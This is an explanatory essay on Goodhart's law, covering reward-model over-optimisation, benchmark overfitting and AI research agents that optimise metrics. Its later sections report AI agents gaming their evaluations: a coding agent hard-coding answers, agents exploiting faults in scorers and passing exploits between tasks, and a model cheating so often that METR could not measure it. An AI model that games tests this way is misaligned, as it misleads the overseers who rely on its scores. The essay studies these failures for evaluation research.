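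The name matters more when people use a score to decide whether a model is safe or ready for a job. Even then, they can make a useful check without a complete theory. Desai and colleagues have published their models' scores, so the makers of a new bias benchmark can run it on some of the same models and see whether its scores agree more with those from other bias benchmarks or from reasoning tests.

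## The parallel with proxy optimisation in machine learning

Chatbot developers also use a number in place of something hard to define, in this case how good an answer is. They can't ask people to rate every answer during training, so they collect a limited number of comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same request. They use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a neural network that should score the preferred answers higher, and its score serves as the proxy for what people want.

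In *best-of-n sampling*, the chatbot writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In *reinforcement learning*, an algorithm adjusts the chatbot in many small steps so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. Either method can lead to *over-optimisation*, in which the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. Researchers have measured this under controlled conditions, which makes it a possible model of what benchmarks do to a research field.

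### Gold models and proxy models

To find out when the answers start to get worse, researchers would need human ratings at every stage, which would be expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, instead used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores were treated as the truth. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and checked its answers with the gold model.

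They measured how far optimisation had changed the chatbot with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where $Q(x)$ is the original chatbot's probability of giving answer $x$ and $P(x)$ is the probability after optimisation. It is zero if nothing has changed, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For best-of-n sampling it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With the distance $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and the original chatbot's gold score set to zero, these curves fitted the gold scores well:

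$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\quad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly it erodes. Both depend on the proxy and on the method of optimisation. The best-of-n curve peaks where $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$, at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and its height there is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$:

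| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Ten answers give most of the benefit, and the decline after the peak is slow because KL grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL for the same result, so $d$ is not a fair way to compare the two methods.

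Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trial and error, which could have produced curves that fit only the data used to choose them. But they chose the best-of-n formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the quality of the answers declined less under optimisation. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data worked no better than one, but a single pass over four times as much data worked much better. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

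Noise alone cannot explain the fall. In regressional Goodhart, when quality and noise have equal variance, half of a high score's lead over the average reflects real quality. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of ten answers is about 2.2 above average on the proxy and 1.1 above average in quality. For the highest-scoring of a thousand, the figures are about 4.6 and 2.3. The gap between score and quality grows, but quality keeps improving. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

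The gold model is only a substitute for human judgement. It has the same architecture as the proxies, so their errors may be related. The experiment also can't show what happens when the labels themselves differ from what people want.

### What later experiments have found

The same rise and fall appears with other kinds of proxy. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes models trained on rewards from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions that differed in kind from the training questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240. By step 600 it had fallen to about 28%, while the proxy score had risen to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines for methods that train a chatbot directly on people's preferences, without a separate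 reward model.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) measured the harm against an answer key instead of a gold model. After reinforcement learning, a legal model's accuracy on 320 held-out questions was 43 points lower. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers were 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. On a separate measure of early checkpoints, using 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 while the proxy reward rose. Any initial improvement like the one in OpenAI's curves must have been very brief.

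OpenAI's experiment left open how the achievable gain depends on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit. If the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, then $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ allow an average gain of at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

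where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise the limit. The formula gives a ceiling and does not itself predict a fall.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the peak gold score much better ($R^2 = 0.992$) than $\sqrt{M}$ did ($R^2 = 0.803$). But plain $\log M$ fitted almost equally well (0.990), so the evidence supports slow growth more strongly than it supports the exact formula. If the gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, increasing the data 500-fold across the tested range would raise the gain by only 40%.

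Choosing a good reward model is also difficult. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studied language models that act as judges, and found that a judge with higher accuracy on a fixed test did not always provide a better training signal, so test accuracy is another proxy. Sometimes a version from the middle of the judge's training worked better than a later one. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) suggests that this is likely because the outcome of training depends on how accurately the proxy scores the very best answers. A judge can be right about most pairs of answers because most pairs are easy, but still fail to distinguish an excellent answer from one that only looks excellent.

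### Overfitting as the strong form of Goodhart's law

The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein has argued that overfitting and Goodhart's law are the same phenomenon, and that society should expect more of it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers can't train a model on the goal itself, so they train it on a proxy. For an image classifier, the goal is accuracy on new images, and the proxy is a related measure of error on a fixed training set.
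2. The proxy resembles the goal, so at first both improve.
3. Further training uses up the resemblance. The proxy keeps improving but the goal does not, as Goodhart's law predicts.
4. If training continues, the goal often gets worse, sometimes much worse than at the start. He calls this the strong version of Goodhart's law.
5. This happens with almost any goal, proxy or type of model, so the cause is probably very general.
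6. Schools, markets and governments also pursue proxies and are becoming more efficient at it, so they should expect the same harm.

The first three steps are well supported. The fourth is true of some systems but not others, as one of Sohl-Dickstein's own examples shows. He fits curves to ten data points. A curve with 4 parameters passes smoothly near the points. One with 10 passes through every point but swings wildly in between, while one with 10,000 also passes through every point but stays smooth. The harm is therefore worst when a model has just enough capacity to fit the proxy, and greater capacity can reduce it.

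He also acknowledges that overfitting usually means only that the proxy looks better than the goal, not that the goal gets worse. The calculation with normal noise shows that the gap can grow without the goal getting worse, so evidence of overfitting alone is not evidence for the strong version. Gao and colleagues likewise call overfitting a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes over-optimisation from memorising training data, because an over-optimised chatbot has become better at earning the reward. Testing on new requests of the same kind would expose memorisation, but the reward model would probably score an over-optimised chatbot highly on those too.

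The analogy still suggests defences. Machine learning developers use *early stopping*, ending training when results on separate validation data start to get worse. Sohl-Dickstein's equivalent for research funding is a short deadline for proposals, so that applicants spend less effort polishing them. Developers also add penalties for unusual behaviour, which he compares to a small charge for every email. In OpenAI's experiment, a penalty on KL worked much like early stopping and did not improve the gold score the chatbot reached at a given KL.

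Another common defence is to add random noise. Sohl-Dickstein suggests giving tests at unannounced times, so that students learn the subject instead of cramming. The equivalent for reward models is *soft best-of-n*, which picks an answer at random but favours high scores. An answer with score $s_i$ is picked with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s_i}$, so with $\lambda = 1$ and scores of 1, 2 and 3, the probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%. As $\lambda$ grows, this approaches ordinary best-of-n.

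*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated a proxy that was wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. Once $n$ reached about 50, well-tuned soft selection produced a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. The benefit was smaller in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which tested models that choose actions from images and instructions. No single value of $\lambda$ was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of error. All these methods require choosing how much noise, penalty or training to use, and choosing well requires some separate information about the true goal.

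### When more optimisation does harm

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether keeping KL low is enough to prevent over-optimisation. It models the proxy score as $U = V + X$, where $V is the true quality and $X$ is the error. The answer depends on whether the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve.

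Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. A chatbot that gives such answers 0.5% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by more than 5. Its KL divergence from the original chatbot is only about 0.07 nats. If it uses errors above 100,000 instead, a rate of 0.005% is enough for the same increase, and the divergence drops to about 0.001 nats. Average quality stays about the same because nearly all the answers are unaffected. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, raising the average error by 5 would require a divergence of at least 12.5 nats.

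When the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a chatbot can get an enormous reward with only a tiny KL divergence from the original model, without becoming more useful. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although they prove only that usefulness fails to improve, not that it falls below its starting level. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and there is no limit to how good an answer can be, relaxing the KL penalty keeps improving the answers.

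They then tested two open reward models, whose scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for unusual inputs with very high scores, but using the highest-scoring input 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. So heavy tails probably do not explain the fall in OpenAI's experiment, unless its reward models were different.

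Kwa and colleagues think the explanation is that error depends on quality. In one of their examples, the proxy adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of answers within one standard deviation of average quality, and scores all others exactly. Nearly all the highest scores then belong to middling answers with large positive errors. Choosing only the very highest scores therefore leads to answers at most one standard deviation better than average, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

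Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) seem to disagree in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They conclude that dependence between goal and error does not change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed, but their result presumably covers milder kinds of dependence than this example. They do find over-optimisation when the error is heavy-tailed and depends on the goal.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a different explanation that involves no noise. They used small artificial environments, such as a grid that an agent has to cross, with randomly generated true rewards and proxies. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they increased the optimisation pressure. Because the rewards were random, this percentage does not show how often a carefully designed proxy would fail.

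A student's essay illustrates their geometric explanation. Suppose the student has three hours, and each unit of accuracy takes two hours while each unit of polish takes one. The teacher wants accuracy, but the grade is accuracy plus polish. The most direct way to raise the grade is to increase both equally, until the three hours run out with one unit of each. After that, the student can raise the grade only by giving up accuracy for polish. Spending all three hours on polish raises the grade from 2 to 3 but reduces accuracy from 1 to 0.

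If accuracy instead takes one hour and polish takes two, the student gives up polish for accuracy. The grade again rises from 2 to 3, but accuracy rises from 1 to 3. Raising the same proxy can therefore increase or decrease accuracy, depending on what the student has to give up to raise it.

Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for early stopping. It requires an estimate of $\theta$, the largest plausible angle between the directions of the proxy and the true goal. Optimisation stops when the gain in the proxy per unit of change falls below $\sin\theta$ times its initial rate. In the essay example, $\theta$ is 45° and the rate drops from 1.41 to 0.45, below the threshold of 1, when time runs out. The student stops there, with one unit of accuracy. This prevents the loss in the first case but also forgoes the improvement from 1 to 3 in the second. In their experiments, the rule avoided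 every fall in true reward, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

### Comparing a training run with a research field

The table sets reward-model training beside research on a shared benchmark.

| | Reward-model training | Research on a benchmark | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | A training algorithm or best-of-n | Researchers who publish and copy what scores well | Holds |
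| Proxy | A learned score for each answer | An average score on a finite test set | Holds for random error |
| True goal | Answers that people want | Good results on fresh data and in real use | Holds |
| Strength of pressure | Up to 60,000 attempts per request | Thousands of methods for the whole test set | Mostly breaks |
| Feedback | A score for every answer | Often one number per method | Breaks |
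| Life of the proxy | Usually fixed during a run | A field replaces it after some years | Breaks |
| Typical outcome | Quality rises, then may fall | Scores are too high but quality still rises | Breaks |

The parallel is closest for selection under noise, where the same mathematics applies. Aouad and colleagues trace the $\sqrt{K}$ in their formula to earlier work on bias in adaptive data analysis. Choosing with a KL budget of $K$ can raise the average of a normally distributed quantity by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This bound limits the real gain when $\sigma$ is the spread in true quality, and limits how much selection inflates a test score when $\sigma$ is the standard error of that score.

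For example, suppose a field picks the best of 15,000 methods, about the number of papers with CIFAR-10 evaluations, and nobody adjusts a method in response to earlier scores. This is 8.6 nats of selection, not much less than the 10 nats for picking the best of 60,000 answers. But best-of-n applies its 10 nats to a single answer, while the field selects on an average over 10,000 images. For methods that are about 90% accurate, that average has a standard error of 0.3 points, so selection can inflate the winning score by at most about 1.2 points.

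Researchers react to scores, and the majority-vote attack shows that doing so can inflate them much more. But each score on a 1,000-item test provides at most 10 bits of information, and researchers ignore many of the scores they see. In the legal study, the training algorithm received about 15,000 rewards and could adjust the model after each batch. An automated search that could test a benchmark thousands of times would resemble this training more than ordinary research.

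Sampling error on a benchmark is also light-tailed, since a score is an average over many items and cannot exceed 100%. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes optimisation as benign when the goal has a heavier tail than the error. This may be true of a field in which a few methods are far better than the rest and scores are off by a point or two. Contamination and leakage can cause much larger errors, and researchers who pick the method with the highest score will then tend to pick one whose score is inflated.

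Scientific fields also change their proxies. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated a similar process by repeatedly training a new reward model on fresh labels. Over-optimisation decreased with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and over-optimisation never disappeared. A new benchmark likewise helps only if it does not repeat the old one's faults, and SWE-bench Pro repeated several.

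Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed objective tends to cause a catastrophe under certain conditions. They note that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and that developers can typically fix them by changing the objective. A research field that can criticise and replace its benchmark does not meet the fixed-objective condition, although it may be slow to make the change.

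The clearest difference is that the latest methods for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet did better on the new images than earlier methods, whereas under the strong version of Goodhart's law they should have done worse. Density functionals may be an exception, since their electron densities seem to have become less accurate for a time while developers were improving the energies. But those developers fitted parameters directly to their proxy, which is closer to training on a reward than to comparing finished methods.

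A larger test set reduces the inflation from selection, but not the other gaps between score and goal. Extra comparisons helped in the experiments of Aouad and colleagues because the gold model that supplied the labels also defined the truth. If human raters tend to prefer confident answers, a million more comparisons will only train the reward model to match that preference more precisely. Similarly, the student's teacher would have the same difficulty with ten careful graders instead of one if they still gave credit for polish.

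## AI research agents that optimise a metric

A *research agent* is an AI system that proposes, runs and selects experiments by itself. Most current ones are language models that can write and run programs, and they work in a loop. To improve an image classifier, for example, an agent does the following:

1. It changes something in the training program, such as the size of the network.
2. It trains the classifier and gets a score on a validation set.
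3. It keeps the change if the score beats the best so far, and otherwise goes back to the old program.
4. It uses what it has learned to choose the next change.

An AI agent that optimises a metric selects for what scores well, much as a research field does when researchers publish and copy high-scoring methods, but the agent is far faster. If a training run takes ten minutes, one agent can make 144 attempts in a day. The selection pressure is also easier to measure, because a computer can log every attempt an agent makes, whereas nobody knows how many unpublished runs preceded a record on CIFAR-10. Researchers can also start a fresh copy of the agent that has never seen the earlier scores, which they cannot do with a person.

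### Short prompts and one-bit feedback

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, used fresh copies to test one explanation for why reusing image benchmarks has done so little harm, which is that successful methods have short descriptions. They gave Claude agents eight datasets. The tasks were to predict income from census data, classify artificial gene data, judge the sentiment of sentences, classify images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, generate images, model text and train a reward model. Each dataset had a training set, a validation set and a holdout that no agent saw.

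An agent called the explorer worked on each task for up to several hundred rounds. It received its validation scores but could not see the validation examples. Its validation and holdout results stayed close on all eight datasets, with no sign of overfitting.

Whenever the explorer set a new record, another agent condensed its strategy into a prompt of at most 64 or 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A fresh agent, the reproducer, received only this prompt and the training data. It matched the explorer for 38 of 41 records at either length. With an empty prompt, reproducers did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so their gains came from the prompts. The explorer had made about 30 unusual choices for the text model, yet a 16-token prompt was enough to reproduce its performance. With 8 tokens, performance dropped sharply.

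The standard for a match was lenient. The reproducer only had to come within 5% of the explorer's result, so if the explorer reached 94% accuracy, a reproducer with 89.5% would count. The experiment therefore shows that most of an explorer's progress fits into a short prompt, though the last point or two, where overfitting would be hardest to notice, may not.

Bertran and colleagues also reran the search with feedback that showed the explorers only whether a new model had beaten their best one, without giving a score. This is a stricter version of Blum and Hardt's Ladder, which publishes a rounded score. The explorers did as well as before or slightly better on all eight holdouts.

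One-bit feedback also allows a guarantee, which comes from counting possible histories, as with the Ladder. With $N$ possible sequences of yes and no answers and $n$ validation examples, the error in accuracy is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 attempts and at most seven records. The first attempt always sets a record, so the other six can fall anywhere among the remaining 49 attempts, which gives $\binom{49}{6}$, or about 14 million, possible sequences. To be 95% confident about all seven records at once, they gave each one a failure probability of 0.05/7. With 5,000 validation examples, the margin for the seventh record is

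$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2 \times 14{,}000{,}000 \times 7 / 0.05\big)}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.047$$

The reported accuracy is therefore within 4.7 percentage points of the true accuracy, however the agent used its feedback. On the five classification datasets, the measured gaps between validation and holdout accuracy ranged from 0 to 1.9 points.

The same formula gives only a weak bound for the prompts. If the agents' vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are so many possible 32-token prompts that the margin on 5,000 examples is about 20 points. The evidence that these strategies generalise therefore has to come from the holdout scores. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the validation set and the holdout are two halves of the same public evaluation set. The agents' knowledge of network design comes partly from years of research on those images. If some of that knowledge suits these particular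 images, it would raise both scores equally, and detecting this would require newly collected images.

### Agents told to maximise the validation score

A reproducer with a short prompt should not be able to match a high score that comes from peculiarities of the validation set. To check this, Bertran and colleagues tried to cause overfitting. They told the explorers that their sole objective was to maximise the validation score, and let them see the validation examples and their labels. For several tasks they also used much smaller validation sets, such as 200 images instead of 5,000 for CIFAR-10, or added wrong labels.

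The agents began to train on the validation data. For 38 of the 102 records, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Reproducers with 128-token prompts matched none of these 38 records and failed to match 6 of the other 64.

The compression test therefore detects large amounts of overfitting very well, but a bias of one or two points would have counted as honest under the 10% threshold. The experiment does not show that telling an agent to maximise a score is enough to make it overfit, because the instruction came with access to the answers. Training on the answers is also closer to contamination than to the gradual tuning that people worry about on public leaderboards.

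### Overfitting or unreliable scores

Earlier research agents seemed to overfit. Their results improved for some hours and then got worse, while their validation scores kept rising. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, suspected that the validation scores were unreliable. They tested a system from Meta on 30 Kaggle contests, using eight graphics processors for up to 72 hours. Their main measure was the percentile rank the system would have reached among the human entries.

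In one version, the agents split the data as they liked and reported their own scores. In the other, the researchers fixed the split in advance, hid the labels and scored every solution with a separate program. They also kept some data out of the search and used it to choose the final solution.

| Scoring | Rank after 24 hours | Rank after 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| By the agents, with changing splits | 56.8 | 56.3 |
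| By a separate program, with a fixed split | 71.8 | 76.0 |

(The text of the paper puts the benefit at 13.0 and 18.4 points, slightly less than these averages imply.)

Changing splits between solutions can inflate the best score. Suppose 100 equally good solutions each have a score with a standard error of 2 points. If every solution has its own split, the errors are independent, and the best score will be about 5 points too high. If all the solutions share one split, an easy split raises all their scores equally. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors, the bias is only 2.5 points. Calling the variation between splits "noise" explains the source of the bias but doesn't make it harmless, because picking the solution with the luckiest split is still a selection effect.

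A fixed split brings back the risk of adaptive overfitting, because the agents keep reacting to scores on the same examples. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested for this by choosing the final solution using the same data that had guided the search. The chosen solutions kept improving as the search went on, whereas overfitting should have made them worse. They were also almost as good as those chosen using unseen data.

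This is good evidence against adaptive overfitting in searches of this length. The evidence that noise caused the earlier decline is weaker, because the fixed procedure changed several things at once. It also prevented errors in the agents' own scoring code, some of which had given poor solutions perfect scores. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting may still appear when agents have more computing power.

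### A wrong prediction about memorisation

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, studied agents on a real product, an application that checks whether people recite the Quran correctly from memory. The agents had to write a program that uses an automatic transcript to identify the recited verses, split the text by verse and reject recordings that are not recitations. The score adds up the errors on these three tasks, so lower is better, and a program that rejects everything scores 2.

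Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each made three attempts, of up to an hour, at improving a program. At first they were scored on the same 258 recordings that they used to improve their programs, and the error reports showed the right answers. Codex reached an average score of 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078. But unlike Claude Code's programs, each Codex program had between 19 and 41 verse numbers written directly into its code, some of which were the answers for particular recordings.

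Askarbekuly and colleagues therefore expected that Codex's solutions would not transfer to new recordings. For a second study, they held back 107 recordings and told both agents so. They also removed the answers from the error reports and stopped the agents from seeing one another's work. The memorised answers disappeared, and the average results were as follows:

| Error | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
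| Recordings used for improvement | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Held-out recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Held-out recordings, without the rejection part | 0.121 | 0.085 |

Only two of the held-out recordings were not recitations. One Codex program accepted one of them, which added 0.5 to its error and accounts for Codex's worse total. Codex's programs did better than Claude Code's on the main task of finding and splitting verses, although the researchers had expected the reverse.

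They had also predicted, and reported, a much larger gap between the two sets of recordings for Codex, at 0.231 against 0.052. Most of that difference also comes from the one recording. Without the rejection part, Codex's gap is about 0.065. The better program therefore had a slightly larger gap, so the size of the gap alone is a poor guide to which program to use.

With three attempts per agent, none of these differences is certain. The study also cannot show which of the held-out set, the missing answers and the warning stopped the memorisation, because all three changed together. The reversal concerns new programs, and the programs with memorised answers were never tested on unseen recordings.

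### Testing agents outside the selection set

In all these studies, the held-out data were of the same kind as the data that guided the search. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also looked at different kinds of task in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, which applied the loop to a research agent itself. An outer agent rewrote the code of an inner agent, but not its language model, and graded each new version on a set of research tasks, using data that the inner agent never saw. It kept a version only if the grade beat the best so far.

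In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco AI, the researchers' company, had developed over two years scored 0.749. Hiding the data prevents the inner agent from tuning its solutions to the grade. But the outer agent still picks the best of about a hundred noisy grades, so 0.778 is probably somewhat too high.

To check whether the gains were real, Srikanth and colleagues ran the original agent, the version from step 47 and the final version on four benchmarks not used in the selection, covering programming contests, Kaggle contests, machine learning research and weather forecasting. Both later versions beat the original on all four, and the final version matched or beat the company's own agent on all four. But the final version beat the step 47 version on only two. The outside tests thus confirm a real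 improvement up to step 47, but give no clear sign of a general improvement after that, although the grade kept rising.

Some of the rise in the grade may also have had little to do with research ability. The final agent includes a fix for a fault in how one task was scored. It also includes a rule against picking lucky results, but when the researchers replayed the rule on the outside benchmarks, it never changed which solution the agent chose. When they put the version from step 47 in charge of the outer loop, it reached an average grade of 0.780, against 0.782 for the company's agent. With three runs each, this does not show that better agents are also better at improving agents.

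Gains seem to generalise less when the selection set is narrow. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, had an agent tune a harness on three tasks that involved making computer systems faster. Scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.12 on those tasks and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same type, but did not clearly improve on unrelated types of task.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

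In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) scored their agents on several benchmarks at once. The agents, which run on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that make small language models less prone to ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception or flattering the user. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve scores on three to five benchmarks.

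A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the gap it closes between the original model's result and a perfect result. The agents' overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which makes it pointless to specialise in one benchmark. For example, a method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, although its ordinary average is 60%, while one that closes half the gap on all three scores 50%.

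The researchers kept three kinds of evaluation from the agents:

- **A further benchmark for each behaviour.** The agents never saw it or its name. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on it for all ten behaviours.
- **Audits with Petri,** a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The best methods did better than the untrained model in almost every case.
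- **Larger models,** from 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the ones the agents worked on. The improvements persisted there too.

Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit and to try on larger models, so it was not a pure test at every stage. The Petri results are cleaner evidence because they were not used to select anything. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise, which suggests that the variety of benchmarks mattered, as in the harness experiment.

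The agents' best methods beat proposals from 28 experienced human researchers. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' figure is also biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

### Exploiting the scorer

An agent can also get a high score without doing the task by exploiting a fault in the scoring. As with an over-optimised chatbot, fresh examples may not expose this if the same scorer marks them, so the exploit widens the construct gap rather than the fresh-data gap. The compression test could also miss the exploit, because a short prompt might be enough to pass it on.

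Li and colleagues looked for exploits in 252 solutions, the best of three attempts by each of seven models on 36 tasks. Sixteen solutions (6.3%) exploited the evaluation, eight of them produced by GPT-5.5, and only three (1.2%) used a new approach. The 6.3% may overstate how often agents exploit evaluations, because a successful exploit scores highly and so is more likely to be the best of three attempts. A language model classified the solutions, and people checked only those that might be new.

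Exploits can spread from one task to another. In one experiment, Li and colleagues let models write down lessons from a task they had finished and use them on new ones. One model's largest apparent gain, 0.62 on a 0-to-1 scale, came from a lesson on how to raise its score without doing the work faster.

Optimising a score does not always make agents exploit the measurement more often. Srikanth and colleagues gave their agents 38 tests that involved speeding up small pieces of code, then checked whether the code was also faster in real programs. The original agent exploited the measurement in 21 tests (55%) and the final one in 12 (32%). The drop is encouraging, but the sample is small. The company's own agent did so in 15 tests, which is too close to the final agent's 12 to distinguish the two.

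Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs of their agents and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. This is reasonable when the aim is to find a good training method, because plenty of other runs remain. The right choice is less clear when the aim is to measure the agent's ability.

METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Research & Development World reports three answers:

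| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

In an invented example, a model solves three of ten long tasks honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 60% if those five tasks are left out. The rule for scoring cheating can therefore determine whether the model's success rate on tasks of this length is above or below the 50% line.

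None of the three rules measures what the model could do working honestly. Counting cheating as failure is probably too harsh, because it assumes that the model would have failed every one of those tasks. Leaving the attempts out assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, although it may cheat mostly on tasks it finds hard. Leaving them out also discards some of the most informative tasks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out, which helps explain the very wide interval. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. More tasks would narrow the interval around 71 hours, but they would not show how the model would have done on the tasks where it cheated.
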